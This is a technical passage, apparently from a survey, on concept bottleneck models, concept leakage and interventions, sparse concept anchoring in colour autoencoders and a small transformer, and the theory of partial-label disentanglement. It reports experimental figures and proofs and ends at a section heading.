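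In their 2022 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained models on a random quarter of the bird attributes, then fitted linear probes for the unlabelled three quarters. The probes were 94.33% accurate on concept embeddings and 91.83% accurate on a hybrid bottleneck of the same size. The difference is more informative than either figure, because always guessing the more common value of a yes-or-no attribute can already give high accuracy. It suggests that supervising whole vectors made the unlabelled attributes somewhat easier to predict with a linear probe than leaving the extra activations unsupervised.

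### The experiment with 22 bird concepts

In the main test of the 2026 argument, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 of the 28 groups of bird attributes, which left 22 labelled concepts. The test compared a hybrid bottleneck with an independently trained one, which served as the leak-free model. The hybrid had 500 free activations beside the labelled concepts and was trained with the intervention loss at a weight of 5.

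The hybrid identified the species correctly for 73.31% of birds, against 47.61% for the independent bottleneck. Its concept scores were almost as good, with a mean AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. Its accuracy rose as the experimenter corrected concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent bottleneck was after all 22, so it must have been using information from outside the labelled concepts.

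Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the hybrid used the labelled concepts in the same way as the leak-free model. Both output layers are linear, with one weight per activation for each species, so the test compared the five activations with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models' lists shared 4.31 of five entries. Two leak-free models with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared 2.01 with the leak-free model. Five activations drawn at random from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05 with the leak-free model's list. The similarity held for longer and shorter lists.

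Without the intervention loss, several leaky designs were almost completely unresponsive to concept corrections on this task, and correcting their concepts did not raise accuracy. These designs included the large hybrid, a jointly trained bottleneck with unbounded scores, and a concept embedding model trained without RandInt. They did respond when all 112 concepts had labels, though less than the independent bottleneck, and the embedding model only barely responded. Adding the intervention loss made all of them responsive with 22 concepts too. Corrections can therefore work in a leaky model, but joint training doesn't ensure that they will.

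*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a different design, again with 22 bird concepts. Without the intervention loss, a model with 20 free variables still responded to corrections, but one with 500 hardly did. Both responded strongly when trained with the loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the main experiments on four more tasks:

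- all 312 bird attributes, many of them noisy
- CIFAR-10, with 143 concepts that a foundation model supplied
- AwA2, a set of animal photographs, with 9 of its 85 concepts
- SUN, a set of scenes in 717 classes, with 102 sometimes ambiguous concepts and about 20 images per class

The intervention loss again made hybrids and concept embedding models highly responsive to corrections. It helped less in models where a correction erases the leaked information. On AwA2, jointly trained bottlenecks with a single score per concept were more accurate than independently trained ones before any correction, but their accuracy dropped at first when the experimenter began correcting concepts. The sufficiency condition predicts this drop, because the correction overwrites leaked information that these models store nowhere else.

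The scene task also shows a possible limit of simplicity bias. With so few images per class, the model can memorise the training set through its free activations, which would make the intervention loss small without using the concepts. To discourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained versions that turned off a random 75% of the free activations at each step.

### Missing concepts or mistaken ones

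Much of the gap between 73.31% and 47.61% probably comes from mistaken concept predictions rather than incomplete labels. Marcou and colleagues gave a linear classifier the true values of their 22 bird concepts, and it identified 84.91% of the birds. A hard bottleneck that had to predict the same concepts from photographs identified 47.87%. Mistaken concept predictions therefore lowered its accuracy by about 37 percentage points, and missing concepts could account for at most the remaining 15 points of error. Free activations can compensate for both problems, because they let the output layer identify the species even when the wing score is wrong.

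The results on AwA2 support the incompleteness argument better. In the same study, a linear classifier given the true values of nine concepts reached 76.20% accuracy, while leaky models reached about 92% from photographs alone. Even perfect predictions of those nine concepts would not have let a linear output layer match the leaky models.

The bird labels also make the corrections look more effective than they are. In the version of the dataset with 112 attributes, all birds of a species have the same labels, so an inserted label can reveal something about the species that the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. The rise in accuracy as labels are corrected comes partly from this extra information.

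### What the free activations may still contain

The weight overlap shows that the labelled concepts have large weights in the hybrid, and that the hybrid ranks them much as a leak-free model does. It doesn't show how much they contribute to an answer, because each contribution in a linear layer is a weight multiplied by an activation. Five concept scores of 1 with weights of 2 would add 10 to a species' total, but 500 free activations averaging 0.5 with weights of 0.1 would add 25. The free activations have no fixed range, so their weights aren't directly comparable with those on the concept scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Given the difference in accuracy, the free activations must determine the answer for many birds.

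The overlap also doesn't show what the free activations encode, which could be beak shape, a second copy of wing colour, or the background. Concept AUC can't distinguish these cases either, because it measures only the labelled scores.

Intervention curves test the network's behaviour more directly, but they average over birds and normally insert correct values. The intervention loss also trains only on correct values, so it doesn't ensure that the network will correctly answer a question such as "would this still be a crow if its wings were not black?", which requires inserting a false value.

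The 2022 study did insert wrong values. Hybrid bottlenecks barely reacted, just as they had responded only weakly to correct values. Concept embedding models tolerated a few errors before their accuracy fell, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the wrongly selected vectors still carried useful information about the species. This tolerance protects a user who makes a mistake, but it also means that information beyond the stated concept can keep the answer the same when the concept changes.

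The minimality penalty of Almudévar and colleagues is meant to keep such information out of the labelled scores. Espinosa Zarlenga counts it among the methods that implicitly encourage sufficiency or localization. A designer can also combine clean labelled scores with free activations. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model should use information that its labels can't describe.

### When only some concepts are corrected

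In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that a correction can make predictions worse even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

Their counterexample can be restated with birds. Suppose the network scores "black wings" as yes or no, and the free activation encodes only whether the answer for "stout beak" is the same. The output layer combines the two to work out the beak shape. The network is given a blackbird, which has black wings and a slender beak, but it wrongly scores "black wings" as "no". The correct answer for "stout beak" is also "no", so the free activation records a match and the output layer correctly infers a slender beak. An expert then corrects the wing score to "yes", but the free activation still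 records a match, so the output layer now wrongly infers a stout beak.

The correction has moved the error from the wings to the beak. In the proof, the beak contributes b times as much to the numerical answer as the wings do. If the network misjudges the wings 1% of the time and b is 10, correcting the wings raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1, even though sufficiency falls short by only about 0.08 bits out of one.

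This doesn't refute the original argument, whose conclusion was not that the conditions alone make a model responsive. The output layer in the proof also fits the uncorrected scores. Training with the intervention loss would favour a free activation that encodes beak shape directly, because this encoding removes the error after correction.

The intervention loss covers only the case in which someone has corrected every concept, but an expert will usually check only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrids with 32 free activations on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, 91.2% of these orders had a point at which the average loss was higher than with no corrections. Corrections tended to do more harm when the set of attributes explained less of the species information.

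Most of this harm was small. The researchers counted any increase in loss above 0.00000001 as harm, and the largest increase along the sampled orders averaged 0.0054 across models. That is about a 0.5% relative drop in the probability typically assigned to the correct species. However, an average over all test birds can hide larger harm to individual birds.

Correcting all 50 concepts also brought little benefit, lowering the average loss by only 0.0019. These labels describe individual photographs, so inserting them reveals less about the species than inserting the shared labels does. The intervention loss also made concept predictions slightly worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.1410 to 0.1558. This experiment isn't a direct repeat of the earlier one, because it uses a different encoder, different labels and a lower weight on the intervention loss. Its results still suggest that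 the steep curves on the 22-concept task won't carry over to every dataset.

Verghese and colleagues add a second loss that penalises any increase in error when one more concept is set to its true value. This loss adjusts the free activations and the output layer but not the concept predictions. With both losses, the share of orders containing a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase fell to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

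Part of the difficulty is that the free activations stay fixed while the concepts beside them change, which produces combinations that the output layer rarely met in training. Marcou and colleagues let the free variables change too. Their model learns how concepts and free variables vary together, and after a correction it shifts the expected free variables by

Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (corrected concepts − predicted concepts)

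where Σ_cc describes how the concepts vary with one another and Σ_rc how the free variables vary with the concepts. If stout beaks tend to accompany black wings, correcting the wings also moves the free variables towards a stout beak. The adjustment is only as good as the learned relationship, and it would be wrong for a blackbird. With the intervention loss, the model identified 68.20% of birds before any correction and more than 90% with all 22 concepts corrected.

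### Unfamiliar photographs and misleading backgrounds

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts two safety objections as legitimate but leaves them unanswered: that leakage makes corrections fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that it encourages shortcuts. The paper treats shortcuts as a general weakness of neural networks that has little to do with concepts. This is true of how shortcuts arise, but the argument is less convincing for corrections, because leaky and leak-free models respond to them differently.

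*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* demonstrates the difference by adding black and white specks to test photographs. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting every concept replaces everything the output layer receives, so the model is equally accurate on clean and noisy photographs. A concept embedding model also passes on information from the photograph. The noise distorts this information and correcting the concepts doesn't repair it, so accuracy stays much lower on noisy photographs even after every concept is corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning.

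Their remedy reduces the leak when the network is unsure. Each concept has a fixed pair of vectors plus a part that depends on the photograph, which carries the leak. The model multiplies this second part by 1 − H(p̂), where p̂ is the concept's predicted probability and H is the uncertainty of that prediction in bits. At p̂ = 0.5 the uncertainty is one bit, so the second part disappears. On noisy animal photographs with nine labelled concepts, this improved accuracy when concepts were corrected by up to about 48% over concept embedding models, and by up to about 41% over the intervention-aware version from *Learning to Receive Help*. Training a model to accept corrections therefore did not by itself protect it from noise. The new model is still vulnerable to noise without corrections. On the 22-concept bird task, noise in 5% of pixels cut its accuracy from 74.54% to 29.69%, and that of ordinary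 concept embeddings from 74.42% to 24.08%.

The researchers tested shortcuts with TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset in which the background predicts the species during training but not in the final test. Correcting a concept such as wing colour can't remove background information that the network has encoded elsewhere. With an incomplete set of concepts and every available correction, their model beat the intervention-aware model by more than 10 percentage points in the final test.

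## The case that unlabelled concepts arrange themselves around an anchor

The bottleneck studies are about keeping unlabelled information out of the labelled scores or storing it safely beside them. Fraser and Wielopolski hope that a few labels can also organise it. If training fixes the position of one concept, they expect related concepts to settle near it without labels of their own, and the remaining concepts to organise freely. Someone who knew where a network encodes "red" would then know roughly where it encodes "orange", and could predict which other concepts an edit to red would disturb.

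The experiments with the Sparse Concept Anchoring method used colours. A colour can be described by three numbers (its amounts of red, green and blue), and it is easy to check which colours resemble each other.

### Colours on a sphere

The network is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a colour's three numbers into a vector z with four coordinates, then divides z by its length, ẑ = z / ‖z‖, which places every colour on the surface of a sphere in four dimensions. That surface has three dimensions, just enough for the three-dimensional range of colours. The dot product ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ of two colours is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite.

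Several penalties are added to the reconstruction error. A separation term applies to every pair of colours in a batch of B = 64:

Ω_separate = (1 / B(B−1)) · Σ (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰, summed over all i ≠ j

The large exponent gives the term a short range. Two colours 8° apart contribute about 0.38 to the sum, and two colours 26° apart contribute about 0.00002, so the term does little except spread out crowded colours.

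The anchor term applies only to examples labelled "red", and pulls them towards the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0):

Ω_anchor = 1 − ẑ · v

In some runs, Fraser and Wielopolski also labelled "vibrant" colours, which are bright and fully saturated, and confined them to a set of dimensions D, here the first two:

Ω_subspace = Σ ẑᵢ², summed over the dimensions i outside D

This is zero for any colour in the plane of the first two dimensions. All vibrant hues get the same label, so the term carries no information about their order.

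Two repulsion terms do the opposite. One, max(0, ẑ · v), penalises every point within 90° of a direction v. The other, Σ ẑᵢ² over the dimensions in D, penalises any use of those dimensions. Both apply to all examples, so neither needs labels.

Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights for these terms that worked, so they changed the weights during training, tuning the schedules by hand while watching the colours move.

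### How sparse the labels were

On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples, or about 0.09%, carried the "red" label. The supervision was less sparse than that percentage suggests, because the samples were repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours and each colour came up about 188 times. At any given training step, the encoder maps all samples of a colour to the same point, so a label on one sample of pure red moves the others too.

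Red's neighbours also received labels. A colour with red, green and blue values r, g and b got the "red" label with probability

p = 0.08 · [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

This is 8% for pure red, 0.8% for an orange with half as much green as red, and 0.03% for yellow or magenta. Over the whole grid, pure red gets only about 15 of the labels under this formula, and 22 colours have an expected count of at least one. Fraser acknowledged in a comment on an earlier version of the experiment that the colours near red were also pulled towards the anchor, with varying frequency. Some of the gathering around red therefore comes from direct supervision. Colours that contain no red, such as cyan, green and blue, are a cleaner test because the formula never labels them.

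### Suppressing red and deleting it

Suppression is a reversible edit. Before the decoder runs, it subtracts the part of the vector that points towards red:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v

The paper's appendix gives a more general version in which the strength of the subtraction depends on max(0, ẑ · v), so it doesn't change colours on the far side of the sphere. Pure red loses almost its whole vector, so the decoder falls back on its default output. If that default is middle grey, the mean squared error for red should be 0.25. The measured error rose from 0.000 to 0.284. The 0.25 is an expected value that depends on the default being grey, though the paper calls it a theoretical bound.

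The geometry also predicts how much other colours are affected, because subtraction moves each colour by a distance equal to the cosine of its angle to red. If the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the squared error should grow with the square of the cosine, so orange should be affected somewhat and colours at right angles to red not at all. Fraser and Wielopolski compared the errors with a similarity score computed from hue, saturation and brightness. In the network they display, squared similarity to red accounted for 99% of the variation in error.

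The prediction needs a formula for similarity, which exists for colours but not for most concepts. In the bird example, someone would still need labelled photographs of beaks to find out whether stout beaks lie near the "black wings" direction.

Deletion permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from the first latent dimension. The network then divides by length, which rescales whatever is left. If red is at (0.999, 0.03, −0.02, 0.02), deletion leaves (0, 0.03, −0.02, 0.02), and rescaling turns this into about (0, 0.73, −0.49, 0.49). The small remaining components now determine the whole vector, so the decoder may output almost any colour. Replacing red with a random colour gives an expected error of one third.

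Deleting the dimension raised the error for red by 0.33, close to this value, and the error for cyan by 0.34. Cyan, red's complement, had settled on the opposite side of the sphere, near (−1, 0, 0, 0). This unlabelled concept had taken up a predictable position relative to the anchor, but the position lay along the labelled dimension, so anyone who deleted that dimension to remove only red would have destroyed cyan too.

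The first attempt at a fix, in a notebook from the same project called *Experiment 2.8*, failed. It used a loss term that repelled all colours from (−1, 0, 0, 0). Cyan moved away and had little error after deletion. However, the term penalises only negative values of the first coordinate, so pinks, greys and greens crowded into red's half of the sphere. After deletion, the greys came out much too bright, and the only saturated colours that remained were greens and blues, which were washed out. The median error rose from 0.000011 to 0.044.

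*Experiment 2.9* suggests that a four-dimensional network could not satisfy so many constraints, and tests more dimensions and layers. The published version has five latent dimensions and two hidden layers on each side. It also adds the second kind of repulsion, which pushes all colours off the first dimension in both directions. The extra dimension matters because colours with a first coordinate near zero still have four others, as many as before. Early in training, repulsion dominates and clears the axis, and then the anchor pulls red onto it.

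The increases in error for the displayed networks were as follows. Lime, purple, black, grey and white showed no increase in any of them.

| Network | Edit | Red | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red anchored, vibrant colours in a plane | Suppression | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Deletion | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Red anchored, no plane | Suppression | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| | Deletion | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Red anchored, axis reserved by repulsion | Suppression | +0.21 | 0.00 |
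| | Deletion | +0.34 | 0.00 |

Reserving the axis protected cyan but used up a whole dimension for one concept. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the project's summary of the paper, lists using many anchors at once as an open problem, because each anchor adds attraction and repulsion terms that may eventually reduce performance on the main task.

### How typical the displayed networks are

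Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks per experiment from different random starting points and displayed one network per experiment. They measured selectivity (the R² between error and similarity to red), reconstruction loss, and how well the latent space matched the intended layout. They dropped a network if another did at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one, then chose the most selective of those left. Unless there is a tie, the most selective of all 60 is always kept in the first step, so each displayed network is the best of 60 on selectivity and the other two measures had no real influence on the choice.

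For suppression, the displayed network's R² of 0.99 was close to the 0.95 ± 0.02 found across 60 runs. Deletion from a reserved axis was much less consistent, with an R² of 0.86 ± 0.15 across runs, compared with 0.98 for the displayed network. Because R² cannot exceed 1, at least one run must have scored about 0.71 or lower if 0.15 is a standard deviation. The deletion scores also use the cube of similarity, a relationship that the researchers observed but did not derive.

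They attribute the variation to the rescaling step, which sends red in whatever direction the remaining components point. Choosing in advance where to redirect the deleted concept may be a simple remedy. In progress updates on Manifund's *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a funding page for the follow-up work, Fraser reports that this solved the problem.

### What the anchor itself causes

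*Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, an early post on the project, makes the broadest claim for the anchor. It reports that the entire latent space organised itself relative to red, with the other primary and secondary colours at regular intervals around a circle. It also notes that training held vibrant colours to a plane. According to the later paper, this plane constraint encouraged the colour wheel to form, and the anchor rotated the wheel until red faced the chosen direction.

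An anchor need only rotate the whole set of colours until red is in its assigned place. Rotating every point on the sphere together preserves the angles between colours, so the separation penalty stays the same. The decoder can undo the rotation in its first layer, so reconstruction need not get worse either. Without an anchor or a plane, nothing in the loss favours one orientation over another. With red fixed, the other colours can still rotate around its axis.

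The experiments with fewer constraints mostly fit this description.

| Constraints | Resulting arrangement |
|---|---|
| None (two dimensions, vibrant hues only) | Hues in the right order around a circle, facing a different way in each run |
| Plane only | Vibrant hues around a circle in the chosen plane, greys outside it |
| Anchor only | Red at the anchor, similar colours close together, no visible wheel |
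| Plane and anchor | Colour wheel with red at the anchor |

The network without any labels comes from *Experiment 1.2*. Its encoder had only two latent dimensions and scaled every vector to length 1, so the colours had to lie on a circle. The network arranged the hues in the correct order without being given that order, and it left a gap between teal and blue, where the training data omitted the hues.

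The order must therefore come from the colours themselves. Small changes in a colour produce small changes in the encoder's output, so similar colours tend to stay close together. This also happens in larger networks. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues found a structure of hue, saturation and lightness in the autoencoder of FLUX.1, a large image generator. If an anchor holds red in place, orange will be nearby because the two colours are similar, even if orange has no labels.

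The plane constraint affected unlabelled colours even in runs without a red anchor. In those runs, Fraser and Wielopolski labelled about 0.11% of samples "vibrant" and then deleted the first two dimensions. Errors rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, but did not rise for black, grey and white. The greys had almost no labels, but they had moved into the other two dimensions. Here the labels did help to separate an unlabelled group from a labelled one. Vibrant hues already filled the circle in the plane, so the greys had to be elsewhere for the decoder to distinguish them from those hues.

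With the anchor alone, the evidence is more mixed. Deletion still damaged cyan, by 0.25, and spared lime and purple, so cyan lay largely opposite red even without the plane, as one would expect of opposite corners of the colour cube. The notebook for this set-up, *Experiment 2.5*, describes the other vibrant hues as arbitrarily positioned, although it shows only one run. In that run, suppressing red turned red-orange green, while yellow, which is closer to green in the data, shifted less towards it. The size of the damage was therefore easier to predict than the resulting colour. The largest reconstruction error before any edit was about ten times lower than with the plane, which suggests that the tidier arrangement made reconstruction less accurate.

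These results show that an anchor makes the position of one concept predictable, and that the data then largely determine what lies near it. They don't show that the anchor brings related concepts closer together than they would be without it. Testing that would require comparing the angles between unlabelled colours in networks trained identically except for the anchor.

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, makes the rotation an explicit step. It replaces a standard normalisation layer in an image classifier. The new layer centres and whitens the activations, then rotates them until example images of each chosen concept score highly on an axis assigned to that concept. The remaining axes can take any directions at right angles to the chosen ones. Fraser and Wielopolski note that concept whitening doesn't reduce the classifier's performance but needs more labelled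 examples than anchoring does. Centring also rules out reserving an axis for one concept. The scores on each axis must average zero, so if images of the concept score above zero, some other images must score below zero, as cyan did.

### The same anchor in a transformer

In 2026, Fraser moved the experiment to a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, here colour names and symbols, and each layer updates a vector for every token. This one learned to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". Its 216 colours were the combinations of six levels each of red, green and blue, and its vectors had 64 dimensions and length 1.

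The network received only arbitrary tokens, never the red, green and blue values, but it still learned how the colours relate. Before adding any anchor, Fraser fitted a linear probe to all the colours but one, used it to locate the colour left out, and repeated this for every colour. The recovered positions formed the familiar colour cube. As the Manifund updates also report, the cube was already present in the vectors that enter the first layer. This is good evidence that the task alone can organise unlabelled concepts, although the cube had no particular orientation. Every colour was nearly at right angles to the axis that Fraser later chose for red, as random directions in 64 dimensions usually are.

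The labels were coarser than those used for the autoencoders. They marked a whole equation as containing something red, without identifying which token, and covered about 0.12% of the training lines. Colours close to red again received some labels. Pure red accounted for 31% of the labelled lines and the ten reddest colours for 85%.

In the first anchored run, Fraser deliberately left out the repulsion terms. Red moved to its axis, but the other colours moved towards it as well. The anchor term also pulled every token in a labelled line equally, so in "red + blue = purple" it pulled the plus sign, "blue", the equals sign and "purple" towards the red direction as strongly as "red". After training, whenever the first colour was red, all the other positions in the line pointed towards the anchor too. An anchor can therefore influence unlabelled concepts well beyond the related ones, and in this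 case it made the red direction less informative. The problem did not show up in task accuracy, which stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored network's.

Adding repulsion from the red axis restored much of the separation. Limiting the pull to the first colour in the equation worked even better, and the two together did somewhat better still. But labels on ordinary text would rarely identify the exact word that carries a concept, so Fraser looked for a way to let training find it. The solution replaces the average over positions with mellowmax, a soft version of the minimum. For n positions at distances dₖ = 1 − ẑₖ · v from the anchor, it has the form

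Ω = −(1/ω) · ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−ω dₖ)]

where ω sets how strongly the term favours the nearest position. Each position's share of the pull is proportional to exp(−ω dₖ). If one of five tokens is at distance 0.2, the other four are at distance 1, and ω is 5, the nearest token gets 93% of the pull instead of 20%.

With this change, most of the alignment was at the red token. The change worked even when either colour in the equation could trigger the label, and it matched a version that was given the position to pull. Colours unlike red stayed as far from the axis as they had been without an anchor, and reddish ones were partly aligned with it. Only the softest pooling setting gave a smooth gradation from red to non-red in every run. The repulsion also had to vary during training, because a constant repulsion with the same total strength lost the gradation.

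Linear probes recovered the colour cube from the anchored networks about as well as from the unanchored ones, although the comparison was noisy. This again fits the idea that an anchor that works as intended moves one concept to a known place and leaves the relations among the rest largely unchanged. The order Fraser wanted around red appeared only after repulsion and pooling had limited the anchor's influence.

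Fraser plans to try suppressing or deleting red in the transformer next, but has not yet reported any attempt. Success in the autoencoders is weak evidence that this will work, because their four or five dimensions left little room for a second copy of red, while the transformer's 64 leave plenty. A transformer also moves information between tokens, and *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* acknowledges that later layers might recover a deleted concept from other positions in the text.

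*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* also argues that anchoring creates no incentive to hide a concept, because the loss affects only where the network represents it. That seems right for the attraction term, but the repulsion terms penalise every example that uses the reserved axis, including unlabelled reds. A network with spare dimensions could reduce that penalty by encoding some of red elsewhere, where deleting the axis would not remove it. Gradient routing, a related method that restricts which weights an example can update, also aims to confine a concept to a known place, so it too has to prevent the concept from being encoded elsewhere.

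## The case that partial labels leave the rest undetermined

In the colour experiments, the anchor fixed one direction on the sphere, but the other colours could still rotate around it without changing the loss. The more general theoretical argument against expecting order from a few labels is that they determine what the supervised dimensions s encode, but many remainders r fit the same s equally well, and most of them would be hard for a person to read.

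The argument is a change of variables. Suppose an encoder turns a photograph into (s, r), where s is the supervised dimensions and r is the rest, and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from them. Now replace r with r′ = h(r, s), where h is any function that can be inverted when s is known. A second decoder that inverts h and then runs the first decoder rebuilds the same photographs. The concept loss is also the same, because s hasn't changed. So a network that keeps beak shape and pose in separate unsupervised dimensions can have the same loss as one that stores two mixtures of them.

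A loss that also restricts the distribution of r, as the prior in a variational autoencoder does, rules out some of these alternatives but leaves infinitely many others.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider two or more independent factors z, so that p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). They prove that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and yet

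∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The inequality means that changing any one original factor changes every coordinate of f(z), so the two descriptions are completely entangled with each other.

The simplest case is two independent normal variables, z₁ and z₂, with equal variance. Rotating them by 45° gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent and normal with the same variance, but each mixes the two originals. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back.

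A model built on z and a model built on f(z), with its decoder adjusted to match, generate the same distribution of photographs. An unsupervised method has only the photographs, so it can't tell which model has the true factors. Locatello and colleagues add that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) can exploit. But in their experiments on more than 12,000 models, the choice of method seemed to matter less than random seeds and settings, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels.

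Labels for wing colour solve this problem only for wing colour. If r contains two or more independent factors, one can rotate them among themselves without changing s, so the theorem applies to r just as it did to z. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) point out that the theorem stops applying once some photographs have labels for every factor. They describe earlier semi-supervised autoencoders, including those of Kingma and colleagues and Siddharth and colleagues, as separating the labelled factors from other latent variables that "themselves remain entangled".

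Even a remainder r with a single yes-or-no value can mix the labelled attribute with the unlabelled one. In the counterexample of Verghese and colleagues, r records only whether the answers for "black wings" and "stout beak" match. Among the four species, this r is independent of wing colour, takes each value half the time, and identifies the species when combined with s. Without beak labels, no statistical test could distinguish this r from beak shape. But switching a crow's wings to "not black" with r held fixed produces a robin, whereas it would produce a cardinal if r encoded beak shape directly.

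### What labels on one factor guarantee

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide disentanglement into two properties that make this failure precise. The supervised part s is consistent with wing colour if redrawing r while s stays fixed never changes the wing colour in the generated image. It is restricted to wing colour if changing s while r stays fixed changes nothing else. Let G generate an image from s and r, let W measure the image's true wing colour, and let V measure all its other true factors. Then

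consistency: E‖W(G(s, r)) − W(G(s, r′))‖² = 0

restrictiveness: E‖V(G(s, r)) − V(G(s′, r))‖² = 0

where r and r′ are two independent draws for the same s, and s and s′ are two independent draws for the same r. A representation disentangles wing colour if it has both properties. Neither one requires the true factors to be independent of each other.

Labels on a factor guarantee consistency. The proof assumes that each image determines its factors exactly, and that the model exactly reproduces the joint distribution of images and labels. In the real data, the label always agrees with the wing colour in the image. If the generated pairs of image and s have the same distribution, s must also agree with the wing colour, whatever value r takes. The same reasoning applies to the encoder, so among real birds with the same wing colour, s can't vary with beak shape. That would exclude the leaky soft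 scores described earlier, but only because this theorem requires s to match the labels exactly, which the loss of an ordinary bottleneck does not require.

Labels on a factor do not guarantee restrictiveness. In Shu and colleagues' counterexample, the labelled factor is an angle, and the two unlabelled factors are the coordinates of a point sampled uniformly from a disc. The learned generator rotates the point stored in r by the labelled angle before rendering it. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of points on the disc, so the model matches the distribution of images and labels perfectly. Yet if r holds the point (0.5, 0), changing the angle from 0° to 90° also changes the unlabelled coordinates to (0, 0.5).

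This asymmetry matters when using the labelled dimensions. Reading s reveals the wing colour, and editing r can't change it, because consistency of s is mathematically equivalent to restrictiveness of r. But the usual intervention is to edit s, and the labels don't guarantee that this will change only the wing colour. Training on pairs of images that differ only in wing colour would guarantee restrictiveness, even without labels for the colours. Such pairs are hard to find among photographs of birds, though they are easy to generate for synthetic shapes.

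### Three remainders for the same data

Real factors are often correlated, which adds a further problem. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of body height and foot length in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*. The following calculation uses invented numbers for those two factors as an illustration.

Let a be height and b foot length, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. Only height has labels, and the network learns it perfectly, so s = a. For any number k, the remainder could be

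r = b + k·a

because the decoder can recover foot length as b = r − k·s. Reconstruction is perfect for every k, and so is the concept score. The other properties of r follow from its covariance with height, 0.6 + k, its covariance with foot length, 1 + 0.6k, and its variance, 1 + 1.2k + k². Raising s by 1 with r held fixed changes the decoded foot length by −k.

| k | Remainder r | R² of a probe for height on r | Correlation of r with foot length | Change in decoded foot length when s rises by 1 |
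|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.6 | b − 0.6a | 0 | 0.80 | +0.6 |
| 1 | b + a | 0.80 | 0.89 | −1 |

When k = 0, the remainder r is exactly foot length, and editing height does not change it. A probe can still predict height from r with an R² of 0.36, but only because taller people tend to have longer feet. Treating all recoverable information about height as leakage would therefore mean rejecting the only remainder that matches the human concept.

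With k = −0.6, a probe finds no trace of s in r, and if the two factors are jointly normal, r is fully independent of s. An independence penalty would therefore select this r. It measures how long someone's feet are compared with what is usual for their height, so making a person one unit taller with r held fixed lengthens their feet by 0.6 units. Someone who wants realistic pictures of taller people might prefer this. But r correlates only 0.8 with foot length, so a user who takes it for foot length will misread it.

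When k = 1, the remainder is height plus foot length, so increasing height by one unit while holding the remainder fixed reduces foot length by one unit.

Semi-supervised autoencoders are biased towards k = −0.6 because their prior treats s and r as independent. Träuble and colleagues prove that if the true factors are correlated and the prior is independent, a model can match the distribution of the data only if its representation is entangled. With k = 0, such a model would generate too many tall people with small feet. They also trained 180 unsupervised models on synthetic images in which object size was correlated with viewing angle. Even the model with the best disentanglement score encoded mixtures of size and angle in two dimensions, one along the main line of the correlation and the other across it.

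An independence penalty can be unsafe even when both factors are labelled. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) studied a similar linear problem with noisy observations, a correlation of 0.8 and labels for both factors. They compared ordinary regression with regression under two constraints, then removed the correlation from the test data.

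| Objective | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| With independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| With conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Under the independence constraint, the estimate of each factor subtracted 0.46 times the observation of the other factor, which was the wrong solution even on the training data. Conditional independence requires the two parts of the representation to be independent only among examples with the same value of a labelled factor, so it permits the correlation that comes from the factors themselves. With this constraint, the regression exactly inverted the process that turned the factors into observations, and the only remaining error came from the noise.

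However, the method can't choose k in the height example when only height has labels. Among people of the same height, s doesn't vary, so it is independent of r for every k. Among people with the same foot length, r is independent of s only when k = 0, the correct value, but checking this requires labels for foot length.

Updating the remainder after an intervention, as Marcou and colleagues do, is another way to resolve the ambiguity. They want the remainder to stay partly dependent on the concepts, because a correction to a concept can't propagate to variables that are independent of it. If their update used the correlations in this example, raising s by 1 would shift r by 0.6 + k. The decoded foot length would then change by (0.6 + k) − k, which is 0.6 for every k. The effect of an edit would not depend on which remainder the network learned, but a user could not change height alone, because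 foot length would always follow the correlation in the data.

### Assumptions that determine the rest

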